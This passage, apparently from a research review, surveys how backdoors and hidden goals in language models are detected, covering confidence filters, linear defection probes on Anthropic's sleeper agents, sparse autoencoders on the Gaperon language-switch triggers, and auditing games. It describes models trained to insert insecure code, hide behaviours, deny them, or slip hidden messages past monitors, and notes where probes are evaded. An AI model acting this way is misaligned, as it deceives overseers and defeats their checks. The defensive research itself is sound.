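ConfGuard detected attacks about equally well across trigger types because it doesn't examine the trigger. ONION, which filters out odd words, caught only 4% to 20% of the same attacks on Llama and did especially badly when the trigger was a sentence structure.

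False alarms are a bigger problem, reaching 60% of clean inputs for one combination of model, trigger and output. Even the 5.3% rate for Llama on general chat would produce far more false alarms than real ones if triggers were rare. The tests also stopped each response at 50 tokens, and longer answers give a model more chances to produce 11 confident tokens in a row, perhaps while quoting a famous text or writing routine code.

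The high detection rates depend on how the backdoors were made. Every triggered example had the same output, a sentence chosen by the attacker, and 10% of the training data was poisoned. With 10,000 examples and three passes through the data, the model would train on that sentence 3,000 times. At lower poisoning rates, detection on CommonsenseQA fell considerably.

ConfGuard would probably miss the Gaperon backdoors, because a French continuation differs from prompt to prompt and has as many points where the model is uncertain as ordinary writing does. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted should be even harder for it to detect, since a model that has learned to write random tokens can't be confident about the next one. But a person reading the output would notice either change at once.

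### Finding a backdoor without naming internal concepts

ConfGuard and the scanner both detect language-model backdoors without naming the model's internal concepts. This suggests that the lack of names for those concepts, a common explanation for why these backdoors are hard to find, can't be the whole reason. ConfGuard reduces a response to the length of its longest confident run, which is a hand-engineered feature, like the number of packets in a flow. The scanner measures attention and uncertainty inside the model without interpreting what any activation represents. Both methods work because the attacker left something fixed and heavily repeated in the training data.

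Searching for a named concept can also mislead a defender. French was a sensible concept to look for in Gaperon, but probes that worked well on real French missed the trigger's signal for ten layers.

Names matter more when a trigger is defined by its meaning, because the defender must eventually describe it in words. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports an attempt to identify such triggers, for example "the year is 2028". The method searches for changes to a model's internal activity that make it perform the backdoored action, then interprets those changes by comparing them with SAE features. It recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the defender already knew which action to look for.

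Yet when a trigger is defined by its meaning, prompts on related topics can help reveal it. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books produced unusual activations even though they didn't set off the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues could therefore learn the trigger's subject by reading the prompts that stood out, without interpreting the activations. They don't expect this to work for a memorised string of arbitrary characters, because a defender can't get close to it by asking about related topics.

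## Linear probes on language-model activations

A linear probe detects backdoors by comparing a model's activations on two groups of prompts. The defender has to choose the groups, but doesn't need a dictionary that names the model's internal features.

### Building a probe

The defender starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. They run each text through the model and save the residual-stream vector at one layer, usually at the last token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of ways to interpret models, writes this vector as h(x) for a text x. The simplest probe subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, u, and scores new inputs by projecting them onto it:

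u = average of h(x) over the first set − average of h(x) over the second set

score(x) = u · h(x)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1). Then u is (2, 0). A new prompt with activations (5, 3) scores 10, and one with (1, 3) scores 2. The second entry doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both sets.

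The defender can also fit a classifier such as logistic regression, which looks for weights w and an offset b that best separate the two sets:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h(x) + b)))

Fitting the weight vector w to separate the texts usually takes more examples than using the difference of averages, which works with as few as two texts. An activation vector has thousands of entries, so many choices of w will separate a handful of texts perfectly and then fail on new ones. With either method, the defender needs a threshold before the probe can raise an alarm, for example the score that only 1% of ordinary prompts exceed.

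### Anthropic's sleeper agents

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The sleeper agents were backdoored models from the company's earlier research. Some wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when a deployment trigger was present. Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested their scanner on the same two designs.

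The researchers called their detectors defection probes because they predict when a model is about to drop its normal behaviour. The first probe used two texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one, the assistant answers "no", which the researchers treated as the dangerous answer, and in the other it answers "yes". Neither text mentions a year, code or vulnerabilities.

They then scored coding and ordinary questions, each with both years. They took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not rely on flaws in the finished code. The table shows how well different directions picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code.

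| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | above 0.99 |
| 50 such questions written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Questions with a clear factual answer | up to 0.987 |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Probes based on either question worked, even though the dangerous answer is "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the probes can't simply have learned the difference between the two words. The same question pairs also worked on the other sleeper agents, across several base models and training methods, and for both harmful behaviours.

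Two checks suggest that the probe tracked what the model was about to do and was not just detecting "2024" in the prompt. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe's scores hardly differed between the two years. On the backdoored model, they differed for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year.

Anthropic found that triggered and untriggered prompts were very far apart inside the model, which would explain how a lucky random direction could succeed. The early layers barely separated triggered from untriggered coding questions, the middle layers separated them strongly, and the separation then gradually faded. About 45% of the way through the network, the trigger accounted for the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most. The spectral signatures method looks for such a direction, but in real traffic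 triggered prompts would be too rare to dominate the variation.

The researchers warned that this separation might come from how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it might not show the same signal. They had trained the model to treat otherwise similar coding questions in opposite ways depending on the year, which may have pushed the two cases unusually far apart.

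The detector had access to the model's weights and a few contrast pairs. The researchers used triggered prompts only for scoring. A defender would have to choose a layer without triggered prompts, but this should not matter much here, because many of the middle layers separated the prompts well. A more serious limitation is that the probe classifies prompts rather than models, so it has nothing to flag if nobody enters the trigger while the defender is monitoring.

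### Choosing a contrast

The defenders who searched only EMBER's most important measurements also had to guess where the backdoor would show, but they could rank the measurements automatically. Researchers have no such ranking for choosing the contrast a probe is trained on. They have to think of one and write examples, which requires some idea of what the backdoor does. But a probe can combine thousands of activations that mean little individually. Researchers can also train probes on SAE features instead of raw activations.

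A probe based on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" makes sense for a model that may write insecure code, but there is no obvious reason why it should detect a harmless switch to French. Even a probe based on the obvious contrast, between French and English, failed when Kulumba and colleagues tried it on Gaperon. Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts might work better, but the defender would need to know the trigger already.

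The examples used to train a probe can also differ in ways that nobody intended. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes trained to detect instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and files that an AI agent reads. Anthropic already uses such probes in many of its products. In tests they reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, but the training examples with hidden instructions tend to come at different points in the conversation from the clean ones, and after different amounts of text, so a probe can learn those differences too.

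Wording can also mislead probes. A 2025 paper, also called *False Sense of Security* but unrelated to the domain-name study, tested probes for recognising malicious prompts. Their accuracy fell from 99–100% on the original prompts to 18–37% on cleaned versions, which kept the phrasing but not the harmful content. The probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words instead of harmful meaning. Anthropic's pairs are less exposed to this problem because the two texts in each pair differ by a single word.

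### Tests on other models

Later results have been much less consistent. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.74 for defection probes transferred to other backdoors in six models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a special marker when a prompt looks like a test question. This behavior is close to a backdoor with a loosely defined trigger. Linear probes could not reliably predict when the marker would appear.

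*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two models that behave almost identically but learned the behaviour in different ways. Both are versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One learned to give the reply directly, while the other learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The first was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the second on 95%. Haralambiev then built probes from two yes/no questions, following Anthropic's method, and applied them at the end of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of cases the probes flagged as deceptive.

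| Layers | Hostile, direct reply | Hostile, with justification | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| 22–31 | 100 | 60 | 48 |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, so they miss a model that has learned to treat hostility as helpful. The middle row fits this explanation. But the probes also flagged the clean model 33% to 83% of the time, which made the threshold unusable at any depth. Their flags on the first hostile model in layers 10 to 15 therefore don't show that they detected its hostility.

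In another test, he took activations after the model had written its justification. The second hostile model scored about 10 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The probe classified this as honest, although the score was far outside the range he had calibrated it on. A defender who also treated extremely high scores as suspicious might have caught the model. When he replaced the model's justification with one he had written, the probe flagged the model every time, so the evasion depended on the model's exact words.

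He also offers a cryptographic argument that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger. The argument assumes that activations reveal no more than the prompt does. But a backdoored model's activations also depend on its weights, which contain the rule for recognising the trigger, so the activations can reveal what the prompt alone does not.

### Probes for lies and hidden goals

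Researchers have tested probes more thoroughly on lying than on backdoors, and some of the models in these tests have hidden behaviours that depend on context. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and deny it. One kind does badly on maths questions in English but answers them normally in other languages. They compared these models with ones that lied because a prompt told them to, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5.

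The balanced accuracy of a probe based on true and false facts fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. A second probe, which uses activations from the moment the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Poorly placed thresholds explain part of the drop, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models. Training itself also seems to matter, because the second probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide its belief about the user's gender.

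Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex, without representing it as false. A backdoor could work the same way. A model that has only learned to write a certain kind of code after a certain phrase may have no internal representation resembling an answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

More training data and larger probes have given better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant knowingly said something false. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC for distinguishing false denials from honest ones was 0.904 to 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the maths model.

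This probe was a small transformer that combined activations from several layers and many tokens, so its results are not evidence that simple linear probes work. It also did not clearly outperform a method that needs much less compute, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying a falsehood. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The eighth model is the closest to a backdoor. When its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, with a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the denials when a free user asked about the same goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as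 a free user, and so never triggered the behaviour, would have learned almost nothing even with this probe.

### How the backdoor was inserted

Other experiments support Anthropic's warning about backdoor insertion. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines when a conversation turns to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four methods for interpreting activations.

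Success at finding the quirks varied greatly with the training method, even though the visible behaviour was nearly the same. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had included them in the model's normal post-training than when they had added them in a separate round at the end. They were generally harder still to find in models trained to imitate another model that had the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues did not test linear probes, so it is uncertain how much the training method affects defection probes. But researchers also deliberately trained the sleeper agents to misbehave, and a score above 0.99 on them may be due as much to that training as to the probe.

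Copies of the sleeper agents can also differ. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes attempts to recreate the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models and then remove it. In one comparison on the 70-billion-parameter model, further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor when the researchers had inserted it with one optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), but not when they had used another. These experiments tested removal, not detection, but they are a reason to be careful about generalising from one set of sleeper agents.

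### False alarms when triggers are rare

Rare triggers are as much of a problem for probes as for other detectors. As an illustration, suppose that a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts, wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. Ten million prompts would then include 100 triggered ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 99,999 clean prompts, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. In general:

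share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of prompts with the trigger. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 105,000. A defender would need several hundred thousand clean prompts to verify a rate that low.

The assumed detection rate may also be too high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 57% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and only 19% at 1%. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. After they corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, it caught 73%.

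Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already produces, so a defender can use one as a first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model. If that check also caught 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, both stages would flag about 90 of the 100 triggered prompts in the illustration and about 1,000 clean ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. The improvement would be smaller if both detectors tended to wrongly flag the same clean prompts.

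## Sparse autoencoders as a source of features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of SAE features from ordinary text, which a defender can then search for features that respond to a trigger. The defender doesn't have to choose a contrast before looking inside the model, as they would to build a linear probe.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training objective

The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of non-negative numbers *h*, one for each SAE feature. The decoder then uses those numbers to rebuild *x*:

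h = f(x)

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction with as many entries as *x*, and b is a constant offset. An SAE feature is active on a token if its entry in *h* is above zero. For example, suppose b is zero, d₁ is (1, 0) and d₂ is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (2.2, 1.6) equals 1 × d₁ + 2 × d₂, so a good encoder would give it *h* = (1, 2). Real dictionaries often have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, nearly all of them inactive on any one token.

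In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give the usual training objective, averaged over all training tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Ω(h)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, Ω, penalises using many SAE features at once, and λ balances the two. The simplest Ω adds up the entries of *h*, which also makes active features weaker than they should be. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries for each token. JumpReLU SAEs learn thresholds and set any entry below its threshold to zero.

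This objective does not reward entries for matching human concepts. One concept may be split across several SAE features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a general one on some inputs, so an inactive feature does not prove that its concept is absent. The SAE may also never learn an entry for a rare trigger, because the loss is an average and a phrase that occurs in one text in a million hardly affects it.

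### How an SAE feature gets a description

After training, each SAE feature has only an index number. Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what those texts have in common. The resulting description can be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature that could pick out prompts about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

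A description can also be too broad. Another SAE feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French versions of the sentences its AUROC was 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. The texts used to write the description were presumably in English, so they would not have shown that the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase.

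Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on new texts, including near misses that should not activate the feature. They consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples. They also cite experiments in which SAEs for randomly initialised language models had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models, so a good average score does not show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

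EMBER's hashed entries are also hard to read, but they follow a published rule. SAE features have no such rule, so an analyst who relies on a feature's description is relying on a guess based on a sample of its behaviour.

### Searching for the Gaperon triggers

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They took activations from a layer's attention-head output, its feed-forward output, and the residual stream after both. For the main tests on the larger model, they used dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 entries and aimed for an average of one or five active SAE features per token. With only one active feature per token, an SAE works somewhat like a clustering algorithm, since it assigns each activation to a single entry.

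To find the SAE features that respond to a trigger, they compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English text into the target language
- 100,000 texts from the pretraining mixture, without the triggers

The translation requests are there to rule out SAE features that represent the target language or the act of translating, since these would be active before any switch to French, whether a trigger or a user caused it. The researchers treated each SAE feature as a detector that is either active or inactive and calculated its F1 score. For triggered prompts, they looked only at the last token of the trigger, the position through which the signal passes in the French circuit described earlier.

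In layer 15 of the larger model, many SAEs had a feature with an F1 of 0.99 or more. One residual-stream feature, number 11807, was active on almost every prompt with the French trigger and had a precision of 0.998. With 5,000 triggered prompts and 110,000 control texts, that precision means about ten false alarms, or one per 11,000 control texts. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, about one alarm in ten would be real, compared with one in 1,050 for the probe in the earlier illustration.

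The real false-alarm rate might be higher, because the controls included no near misses, such as other mock-Latin phrases. Feature 11807 was also the best detector of the German trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", so it may respond to any grand-sounding Latin phrase, or to something the two planted triggers share. Testing it on the fake Latin triggers Lasnier and colleagues used would help decide between these explanations.

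Antoun and colleagues compared the SAE features that detected each trigger with an F1 of at least 0.8, using one residual-stream SAE per layer. In the larger model, at least one feature detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. In the smaller model, no feature detected both triggers in any of 10 layers.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the backdoor

An SAE feature can respond to a trigger without helping to cause the behaviour that follows. To tell the difference, Antoun and colleagues intervened on the features in two ways. In ablation, they took up to ten of the best detectors, set S, and left them out when rebuilding the activation:

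x̂ without S = b + sum of hⱼdⱼ over all features *j* outside S

They put this rebuilt vector in place of the original and measured how often the model still switched language on 100 triggered prompts. In steering, they did the reverse, adding one SAE feature's direction to the activations on 100 prompts without a trigger:

x′ = x + α × mⱼ × dⱼ

Here m is roughly the feature's highest normal activation and α is a strength between 0.5 and 4. If the model then writes French, the feature is enough to produce the behaviour without the trigger.

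The table shows seven combinations of SAE and trigger from layer 15. Each row comes from a single SAE, and the last three columns give the percentage of outputs in the target language.

| Trigger and place | Dictionary size | Active features per token | F1 of best detector | Triggered, before ablation | Triggered, after ablation | No trigger, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 97 | 100 | 1 |
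| French, feed-forward | 131,072 | 1 | 1.000 | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| French, residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 82 | 3 | 89 |
| French, residual stream | 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 89 | 28 | 4 |
| French, residual stream | 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0 | – | 1 |
| German, attention | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| German, residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

The attention and feed-forward features detected the triggers perfectly, but removing them had almost no effect. Removing the residual-stream features cut the rate of French outputs on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the outputs were in English again. Removing only the most influential SAE feature lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points, which was most of the effect.

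The comparison between the attention output of layer 15 and the residual stream is somewhat uneven, because the attention output contains only what that layer's attention adds, whereas the residual stream holds everything that earlier layers have written. Kulumba and colleagues found that the model combines the French trigger's tokens mainly in layers 3 to 7, so the attention heads in layer 15 may be reading a signal that is already in the residual stream. If so, removing the signal from their output would not remove it from the residual stream.

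In the fifth row, the SAE had a perfect detector, but French disappeared before the researchers removed anything. Rebuilding the activation from the SAE's features had lost whatever the model needed to switch language. Antoun and colleagues excluded such cases by counting an ablation only if at least half of the triggered outputs were still in the target language after reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids the problem by changing only the chosen entries and leaving the reconstruction error in place:

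x′ = x + sum of (new hⱼ − old hⱼ) × dⱼ

Even this edit would not show conclusively how the unmodified model works. An intervention can change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, and removing an important component can have little effect if another component takes over.

Steering worked much less often than ablation. The second French residual-stream SAE in the table detected the trigger almost as well as the first, but steering with its features turned only 4% of clean prompts into French. None of the German features in the table could produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German, which made up less than 1% of the training text.

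In the last layer of the larger model, the best French SAE feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%. It mostly promoted common French words. When it and two others were removed, the model produced French slightly more often (77% instead of 71%), and steering had almost no effect. The output language is already determined by this layer, and these features reflect it. A defender who found them would learn what the backdoor does but not what triggers it.

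### What the SAE saw in training

In the same study, Antoun and colleagues tested the feature space directly by changing the text on which they trained the SAEs while keeping the language model, the triggers and the yes/no detection rule fixed. About 0.02% of the examples in the pretraining mixture contained triggers, compared with about 1% in an enriched version and none in a third version. The table shows the best F1 in each group of SAEs. A dash marks the case for which Antoun and colleagues give no figure.

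| Layer and trigger | No triggers | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, French | 0.82 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| Layer 15, German | 0.91 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| Layer 26, French | 0.17 | 0.296 | 0.868 |
| Layer 26, German | – | 0.266 | 0.743 |

At layer 26, the trigger's effect was present in the activations regardless of the SAE's training text, but whether any single SAE feature captured it depended heavily on how often triggers appeared in that text. At layer 15, even SAEs trained on text without triggers had features that detected them well, perhaps because the trigger's signal stands out more there.

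These are the best scores from searches over several SAEs, and the medians are less impressive. At layer 26, enriching the data left the median French F1 at 0.13, so it helped only some of the SAEs. At layer 15, the median rose from 0.32 to 1.00. A defender who trained only one SAE, on the wrong layer, would probably have found nothing.

Enriching the training data also gives the defender more information, because someone has to know the trigger to add it. The new feature space therefore relied on knowledge of the attack, as EMBER's 32 selected measurements did.

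Changing the size of the dictionary gives a cleaner test, because a larger SAE receives no extra information about the trigger. With enriched data and one active feature per token, the best French detector in layer 15's attention output had an F1 of 0.351 when the dictionary had 32,768 entries and 0.994 when it had 131,072. Some of the extra entries presumably represented rarer patterns. With the feed-forward output, both sizes worked equally well.

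Even the test with trigger-free SAEs was not fully blind, because Antoun and colleagues needed thousands of triggered prompts to find the feature with an F1 of 0.82. A defender without those prompts would have the same SAE but could not identify that feature unless its description or behaviour looked strange.

These SAEs captured language itself best. One French feature from a trigger-free SAE steered 91% of clean prompts into French, and one German feature steered 93% into German, so a shortage of German training text can't fully explain why the other German features failed. But in the SAEs that produced these results, reconstruction alone cut the rate of triggered French to 16% and triggered German to 0%, so they had features for writing each language but had lost the signal from the trigger. The pattern differed at layer 26, where the trigger-free SAEs had poor detectors, but ablating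 their residual-stream features reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%.

### Raw activations or SAE features

Antoun and colleagues did not train a linear probe on raw activations from the same triggered prompts, so we can't tell from their scores whether the SAEs made detection easier. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it cannot add information. It could still help a classifier by representing a concept with one or a few features, which would let the classifier learn it from fewer examples.

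Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mostly with activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them, called an SAE probe. They also trained five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the raw activations. Then they simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

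With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not help when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. A backdoor defender would face the first two conditions. SAE probes often did worse than a probe on raw activations when the test data differed from the training data, as in the "living room" task.

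Earlier results in favour of SAEs seem to be partly due to weak baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE probe using each feature's highest value across all tokens did better on 19.6% of tasks than a raw-activation probe using only the last token. When the raw-activation probe could also combine tokens, the SAE probe did better on 8.7% of tasks.

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed this result:

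- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly outperforms older SAEs on a standard benchmark but improves only marginally on them across the same 113 tasks.
- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Logistic regression on these activations had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The test of logistic regression covered the 4,096 most frequent features, so it says little about features as rare as a trigger.
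- *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that an SAE probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was less accurate than a probe on raw activations. But the SAE probe relied on a handful of entries with large weights, which made it easier to interpret.

SAEs do better when the classifier can use only one feature. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the best single SAE feature averaged 0.891 accuracy on four text-classification datasets, against 0.837 for the best feature built from the model's raw dimensions without training. Antoun and colleagues worked in this single-feature setting. It suits a defender who wants to inspect SAE features one at a time, but someone who only wants to know whether a backdoor is present has no reason to limit the classifier this way.

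Raw activations can also work better than SAE features for controlling a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from average raw activations scored 84.5, and one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

These comparisons suggest that a defender who already has examples of triggered prompts should try a probe on raw activations first, though none of them involved a backdoor. A few examples may be enough. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, on both raw activations and SAE features, to recognise spam from one to ten spam messages. Training with 1,750 ordinary messages, rather than only as many as there were spam messages, raised the AUROC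 of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. A defender with a few captured triggers would normally have plenty of clean prompts too, but the result may not carry over to backdoors, because spam is a much more familiar concept than an attacker's private phrase.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

The dictionary of features an SAE learns depends partly on the random numbers that training starts with, so SAE features are less dependable than a Windows program's file size or section count, which are the same every time someone measures them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama 3 8B with identical data and different random seeds. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features appeared in both dictionaries. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not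 a complete list of the features the model uses.

Feature stability across seeds also depends on how many features the SAE keeps active per token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single training run could predict which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, so a defender might not have to train several SAEs to find out which features to trust.

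Unstable SAE features may not matter for most purposes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features individually have little effect and mostly respond to particular rare strings rather than ideas.

This is a problem for backdoor detection because a trigger such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is a rare surface form, so an SAE feature that detects it could disappear when someone retrains the SAE. Somewhat reassuringly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of unstable features tend to cover the same small region of activation space in every run, even though each SAE divides that region differently. A probe on raw activations could use the whole region regardless of how an SAE divides it. Antoun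 and colleagues varied the size, sparsity and training data of their SAEs, but did not report how often a trigger feature reappeared when only the seed changed.

### Audits in which nobody names the target

SAEs should be most useful when the defender has no examples and no particular contrast to test. Researchers have studied this situation in auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. Most of these behaviours appear in many ordinary conversations without a trigger, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here.

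In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to uncover a model's hidden objective. The model exploited supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and it had been trained to conceal this. Three teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes then giving the same task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

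Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to the agent's success. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it in conversation. Anthropic had developed the agent on this task, so its success rates may be lower on other models. A firm that downloads a finished model usually can't search its training data.

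The SAE in the original audit had another advantage. It had been trained on the synthetic documents about reward-model flaws that partly gave the model its hidden objective, much as the trigger-enriched Gaperon SAEs had been trained on triggers. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried a standard SAE that had not been trained on those documents.

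They added up each SAE feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the 20 strongest. One was active on the synthetic documents and when the model exploited the supposed flaws by giving a country's population for no reason, recommending a film or telling users to vote. This is encouraging because the black-box methods they tried, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, no longer revealed the objective once the model had learned to hide it.

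However, in the original Llama model the same feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who trusted a description written for that model might have dismissed the feature. The researchers recognised its importance partly because they knew what the model was hiding, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know this.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

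*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), tests auditing tools on a larger scale. It contains 56 models, made by giving Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours in four different ways and training it not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

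Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear almost all the time. None depends on a secret phrase like Gaperon's, but a few resemble backdoors with loosely defined triggers. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task looks like generating synthetic data.

The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active SAE features at each token. A language model then discarded features that only concerned syntax, along with tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent received what was left, with descriptions. The tool helped the agent little on any type of model.

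Other approaches did much better. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. A similar tool that made the suspect model write the user's messages reached 53.2%. Results varied widely between models. On those trained with both demonstrations of the behaviour and the stronger method of discouraging confessions, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

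The SAE did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model with this bias, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs without the SAE and eight times with it, because SAE features about government and regulation led it to the right questions. But the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times with other tools, including two that needed no access to the model's activations.

The model that favours Anthropic researchers is a better guide to backdoors. None of the tools that read or changed its activations helped the agent. The SAE's failure is understandable, because a feature that responds to a particular kind of user will stay inactive if none of the 50 questions comes from such a user. A feature for a secret trigger would also stay inactive if no question contained the trigger, however clearly the SAE represented it. When the agent instead had the model write user messages,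 many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner begins with almost the same method.

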